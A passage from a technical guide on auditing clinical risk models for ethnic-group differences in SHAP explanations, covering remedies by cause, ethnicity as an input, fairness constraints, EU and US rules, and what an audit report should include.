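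The design can't show whether the clinicians preferred the clinical explanation for its content or because it was in words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) suggests that the words matter more. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time, among medical students and members of the public. Occlusion-1 at first seemed easier to understand and more trustworthy, but after the researchers accounted for format, it had an advantage only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart. People can thus prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to how well it describes the model.

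Clinicians who like a SHAP chart may also be judging it by whether it agrees with what they already believe. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP, and many said it matched their clinical experience. One clinician was satisfied that NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, ranked first because that was the expected answer. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Participants also asked for normal ranges on the chart. Comparing a chart with experience can expose an absurd model, but not one that is plausible and wrong for a particular group, such as the model that exaggerates the effect of lactate in group B.

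## Correcting the model and reporting the audit

Clinicians are unlikely to notice when a model's predictions are plausible but wrong for one ethnic group, so developers and auditors have to correct the model. The right correction depends on what caused the difference between groups. Some corrections also change SHAP values in ways that can look like a new problem.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

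| Cause | Remedy | Effect on SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix alone, with accurate predictions in each group | Leave the model unchanged | None; the attribution gap remains |
| A device misreads one group | Use a more accurate measurement and retrain | The feature's values shift, mainly in the misread group |
| Staff test one group less often | Add a feature for whether staff ordered the test | Some credit moves from the result to the decision to test |
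| Too few records from one group | Collect more real records | Values vary less between retrained models |
| A feature has a different effect in one group | Add an interaction | A gap can appear where there was none |
| Predictions are too high or too extreme in one group | Recalibrate that group's predictions | The group's values grow or shrink in proportion |
| Error rates differ at the chosen threshold | Change thresholds or train with a fairness constraint | New thresholds change nothing; a constraint can reorder the features |

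Leaving the model unchanged can be the right decision even when the attribution gap is large. In the earlier linear example, the small group's mean lactate was one unit higher, which produced a signed gap of 0.20. Forcing that gap to zero would lower the predicted risk of patients who are sicker. Before leaving the model unchanged, the auditor should check that each group's calibration slope is close to 1 and that its mean predicted risk matches its death rate.

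Random errors in a device such as a pulse oximeter weaken the link between its readings and death. A model retrained on accurate readings therefore usually has a larger coefficient for oxygen saturation, and the importance of oxygen saturation rises in every group, not only the one the device misread.

More records help only if the model can use them. In the earlier lactate example, data from 400 group B patients would give a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.40 for their slope. But a model with a single slope for both groups also needs an interaction between lactate and group to fit that slope. Adding the interaction lowers lactate's importance in group B, which opens a gap between the groups. An auditor who expected a good correction to shrink the gap would reject this one.

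If a clinical feature explains the different slopes, it is a better interaction term than ethnicity. Parsons and colleagues' proposal to separate early from advanced cancer would give the Dutch model such a feature.

Recalibration by group fits a line to each group's real outcomes and applies it to the original score *f*:

$$g(x)=a_G+b_G\,f(x)$$

In group B, $b_G$ is the calibration slope of 0.40, which turns the model's lactate slope of 0.75 into the true slope of 0.30. If the background data come from group B, all of the group's SHAP values shrink by the same factor, so recalibration can't correct a wrong order. Suppose the model also gives creatinine a slope of 0.40, but the true slopes in group B are 0.3 for lactate and 0.5 for creatinine. If the two features are independent and equally spread, the calibration slope is 0.59. The corrected slopes are then 0.44 for lactate and 0.24 for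 creatinine, so lactate still ranks first.

Recalibrating by ethnic group also makes ethnicity an input to the prediction, even if the original model did not use it. The hospital should show clinicians SHAP values for the recalibrated score, because the original values no longer add up to the risk displayed.

### Whether ethnicity should be an input

The main argument for including ethnicity is accuracy. A model that leaves it out can systematically overestimate or underestimate risk for a group whose risk differs for reasons the other features don't capture, as in Plečko and colleagues' Boston data. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which cardiovascular risk models often performed better with sex and race. The American Hospital Association made a related argument about US regulation, warning that rules should not deter beneficial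 uses of such algorithms.

The main argument against including ethnicity in a model is that recorded ethnicity is an unreliable category that partly stands for access to care, income and how doctors treat people. A model can make these look like properties of the patient. For example, UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged two or under, originally included race because the data showed an association with infection. According to Anderson and Visweswaran, later analysis found that this encoded racial bias and perpetuated disparities in treatment, and the developers removed race from the calculator.

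A race term in such a calculator can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose 6% of children in each of two groups have an infection, but the calculator gives group B a lower estimate for the same symptoms. Doctors then test 80% of the infected children in group A and 50% of those in group B. The recorded infection rates are 4.8% and 3.0%, and the next version of the calculator, fitted to these records, again gives group B a lower estimate.

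Removing ethnicity doesn't remove bias from the rest of the data, because the model can rely on correlated features instead, as Begley and colleagues' income model did. The choice of outcome can also introduce bias. Cornelis and colleagues cite an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a measure of need and underestimated how ill Black patients were, because unequal access to care affects spending.

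Adding ethnicity can also help some groups and harm others. Cornelis and colleagues proved that adding a personal attribute can leave accuracy unchanged in every group while making explanations better for some groups and worse for others. In their example of harm, a model detects pneumonia perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding the white blood cell count changes no prediction, but the explanation now splits the credit between two features, so it is less clear which one drives the decision.

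They then added age and race to a model that predicts whether a patient in MIMIC-III will stay longer than three days. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements. The last two columns report tests of the explanation. One test removes the most important features, which should change the prediction, and the other keeps only those features, which should leave it unchanged.

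| Group | Test patients | Accuracy | Explanation, top features removed | Explanation, only top features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.6 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.4 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| Non-White, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Non-White, 18–45 | 696 | −2.2 | +5.6 | +0.7 |

Younger non-White patients got better explanations and about 15 more wrong predictions. Neither change is reliable evidence. Cornelis and colleagues considered 0.2 points in every group the smallest worthwhile gain. They calculated that any statistical test for a gain that small on these data would have a worst-case error rate above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. By their formula, with four equal groups, a test needs at least 4,000 patients per group to have an error rate as low as 25% for a 2-point gain, and about 400,000 per group for a 0.2-point gain.

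The case for including ethnicity is therefore strongest when a model without it is clearly miscalibrated for a group, no clinical feature explains the miscalibration, and the group has enough deaths to check whether adding ethnicity helps. Otherwise, leaving it out is the safer default. Either way, the auditor needs recorded ethnicity to compare the groups.

### Fairness constraints and error rates

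Developers can reduce a gap in error rates by altering the training data, constraining the training, or adjusting the finished model's output. Changing thresholds by group adjusts the output and leaves every SHAP value unchanged, because SHAP explains the predicted risk and not the yes-or-no decision. Constraining the training produces a different model, so its explanations can change.

Studies often leave out SHAP explanations of the corrected model. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, predicted readmission or death within six months for 6,207 patients. In one type of heart failure, the model's false negative rate for Black patients was 0.78 times the rate for White patients, and altering the training data raised the ratio to 0.87. In the other type, the ratio for Hispanic patients fell from 1.22 to 0.99 after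 training that discouraged group-dependent predictions. The paper's SHAP charts cover only the models before these corrections.

A ratio of 0.78 means that the model missed a smaller share of Black patients, so moving it towards 1 may just mean missing more of them. The paper's main text gives the ratios but not the separate rates, which would show whether it does. Its ethnic shares add up to 126%, so the number of Hispanic patients is also unclear.

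### What equalized odds did to three datasets

Anderson and Visweswaran compared SHAP rankings before and after a fairness constraint, separately for Black and non-Black people. They used three datasets:

- **Urinary infection:** the data behind UTICalc, with seven yes/no features, including race, and 387 test patients.
- **Reoffending:** COMPAS, with nine features and 2,037 test cases.
- **Bleeding:** patients with an irregular heartbeat who took blood thinners, with 210 features and 15,959 test records. The outcome was a major bleed within a year.

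For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. They then retrained each one with a method that maximises accuracy while limiting the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

The constraint narrowed these gaps across the four models, from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16 on urinary infection, from 0.31–0.40 to 0.03–0.07 on reoffending, and from 0.002–0.077 to 0.002–0.044 on bleeding. The table shows what the constraint made worse.

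| Model | Urinary infection, AUROC | Urinary infection, recall | Reoffending, AUROC | Bleeding, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.01 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

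The published figures imply that 138 of the 387 test children had an infection. The neural network identified 73 of them before the constraint and two afterwards. With the constraint, it flagged only five children, so its error rates were nearly equal in both groups. Its accuracy of 64% was no better than predicting that no child had an infection. A developer who looked only at the equalized-odds gap would have considered the constraint a success.

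Only 2.3% of the 24,468 patients in the bleeding dataset, about 560 people, had a major bleed. Yet the accuracy, precision and recall fit a test set in which about half of the 15,959 records are bleeds. The researchers probably copied the bleeding patients or generated similar ones to balance the data. If they did so before separating the test set, near-identical records were in both the training and test data. That would explain why three of the models were almost perfect while logistic regression reached only 0.74. The dataset is therefore weak evidence that a fairness constraint can be added without reducing performance.

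### Whether the SHAP rankings changed

To measure how the constraint affected explanations, Anderson and Visweswaran ranked the features by group importance before and after applying it, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. Each cell gives the correlation for Black people, then for non-Black people.

| Model | Urinary infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
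| Logistic regression | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.76 |

They then tested whether each correlation differed from zero, and labelled the rankings as changed if the test was not significant. But a correlation of zero means that the two rankings are unrelated, which is a far larger change than the one the study was meant to detect. So neither a significant nor a non-significant result shows whether the rankings changed.

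The result also depends heavily on the number of features. The standard formula for this test gives the smallest correlation that counts as stable at the stricter of the paper's two levels, 0.001:

| Dataset | Features | Correlation needed for "stable" |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 7 | 0.95 |
| Reoffending | 9 | 0.90 |
| Bleeding | 210 | 0.23 |

With seven features, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.96, and swapping three separate pairs gives 0.89, which the paper marks as a change. With 210 features, the neural network's 0.76 for non-Black patients counts as stable, although that correlation means a typical shift of about 42 places. Many of those features may have SHAP values close to zero, so their order may not matter, but the test can't show that.

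Logistic regression kept nearly the same SHAP feature order everywhere after the fairness constraint was applied, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97, while the neural network's order changed most on all three datasets. The order changed more for non-Black people in 8 of the 12 comparisons and more for Black people in the other four. A fairness constraint can therefore change explanations by different amounts in different groups, and auditors should repeat the group-level SHAP analysis after applying one.

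The study can't show how much of the change came from the constraint, because retraining alone can change the rankings and the study has no control for this. A suitable control would be to retrain the original model several times with new random seeds and correlate the resulting rankings with each other. If those correlations are typically 0.80, a correlation of 0.82 after the constraint is no evidence of an effect. To claim that rankings stayed the same, the auditor would need an equivalence test. The neural network's new ranking on the urinary infection data should also be read with caution, because the retrained model had almost stopped detecting infections.

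### Training for equal explanation quality

A developer can also try to make explanations equally good for every group during training. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) tried this for hate speech detection in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They used 20,148 social media posts in which people had marked the words that justified the label. An explanation scored higher if it ranked the marked words higher, up to a maximum of 1. The explanation gap was the difference in average score between the best and worst of eight targeted groups, such as women, refugees and Jewish people.

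Their method also trains the model to predict which words people marked, and to make the targeted group hard for a second network to predict from the model's internal representation of the post. The table gives the results for SHAP.

| Training | F1 score | Explanation score | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.724 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| With marked words | 0.732 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
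| With group information hidden | 0.735 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.739 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

Most of the narrowing of the gap came from hiding the group, while the marked words mostly raised the overall score. The improvement in classification is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the ordinary model an F1 score of 0.691 instead of 0.724, a difference larger than the gain from the method.

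Trying this on patient records would first require clinicians to mark explanations. Three annotators per post produced about 60,000 annotations. At five minutes per patient, clinicians would need about 5,000 hours to produce as many. Sampling equal numbers from each ethnic group would reduce that time and give small groups enough patients for a comparison.

Nobody knows the right explanation for a prediction of death. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. Clinicians would tend to mark the features they expect to matter, so training on their markings could produce familiar explanations that hide how the model works. Hiding ethnicity could also remove real differences between groups, as the penalty in Bt-GAN could. A safer first target would be a measure that needs no human markings, such as how much the prediction changes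 when the top features are removed. The developer would also have to check calibration in each group.

### What EU and US rules require

The EU AI Act covers most medical AI that needs approval from an independent assessor. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports a lawyer's estimate that this means roughly class IIa devices and above. Classification depends on intended purpose, so a mortality model that guides treatment would usually be covered, while one that only benchmarks hospitals may not be.

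The duties for these high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duties may also change before they apply. The Commission can waive requirements that device law already covers, and a proposed revision of the device rules would make them the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

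The current duties are general. According to the law firm CMS, training and test data must have statistical properties suited to the groups the system will serve. The European Commission's *Article 13*, on transparency, requires instructions for use that give performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and information that helps explain the output "where applicable". It doesn't require SHAP values or a comparison of explanations between groups. Patients' right to an explanation under the European Commission's *Article 86* is narrower, because it covers only decisions based on systems in the act's own list. It therefore excludes decisions based on a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

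The Digital Omnibus also affects how an audit can use ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Developers of high-risk systems may process it to detect and correct bias, and hospitals that use these systems now may too, though the new provision doesn't oblige them to. Both must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An auditor who expects to repeat the analysis should therefore keep the code and the group-level results.

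In the US, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through patient care decision support tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, among other characteristics, as an input, and must then reduce the risk of discrimination from each one (CustomsMobile, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). The rule covers tools for risk prediction and prognosis, according to Fierce Healthcare, so it applies to mortality models. The US health department (HHS, 2026) confirmed in June that the rule's core protections remain in effect after a court struck down its provisions on gender identity.

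The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it would cover a model with a tiny race coefficient and equal error rates, but not one without race that misses far more deaths in one group. The general ban still applies to both. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a separate new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes. The rule weakens the protection against unequal results by ending the department's use of disparate impact, meaning harm from a policy that looks neutral, as a test of discrimination. Hospitals therefore have to decide for themselves whether to look for many of the problems that a group-level audit can find.

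### What to report

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its purpose, and whether ethnicity affects the output through an input, recalibration or threshold | Each creates a different kind of reliance on ethnicity, and only some appear in SHAP values |
| Every original ethnicity label, the group it went into, and the death rate of patients with no known ethnicity | Different merging rules can make two audits of the same database describe different people |
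| Test patients and deaths in each group | A group with 20 deaths can't support a finding of equality |
| Background data, marginal or conditional SHAP, scale, coding and software version | Changing any of them can change which group seems to rely on a feature |
| Group importance and signed mean for each feature, with intervals | The importance hides direction, and signed values can cancel |
| The share of each group with a real measurement of each feature | Filled-in values can create or hide a gap |
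| The number of tests, the correction for them, and any equivalence margin | Readers need to distinguish "no difference found" from "shown to be alike" |
| Results from several retrained models | A gap may disappear at the next update |
| Error rates at the threshold and calibration in each group | Equal SHAP values can accompany unequal or wrong predictions |
| The accuracy of the explanations in each group, including how much a short chart leaves out | Clinicians see the chart, not the full table |
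| Causes tested, and causes the data couldn't rule out | Case mix, measurement and selection need different remedies |
| For any correction, all of these results before and after, on the same patients and background, plus the unchanged model retrained | Otherwise readers can't separate the effect of the correction from ordinary variation, or see who lost accuracy |
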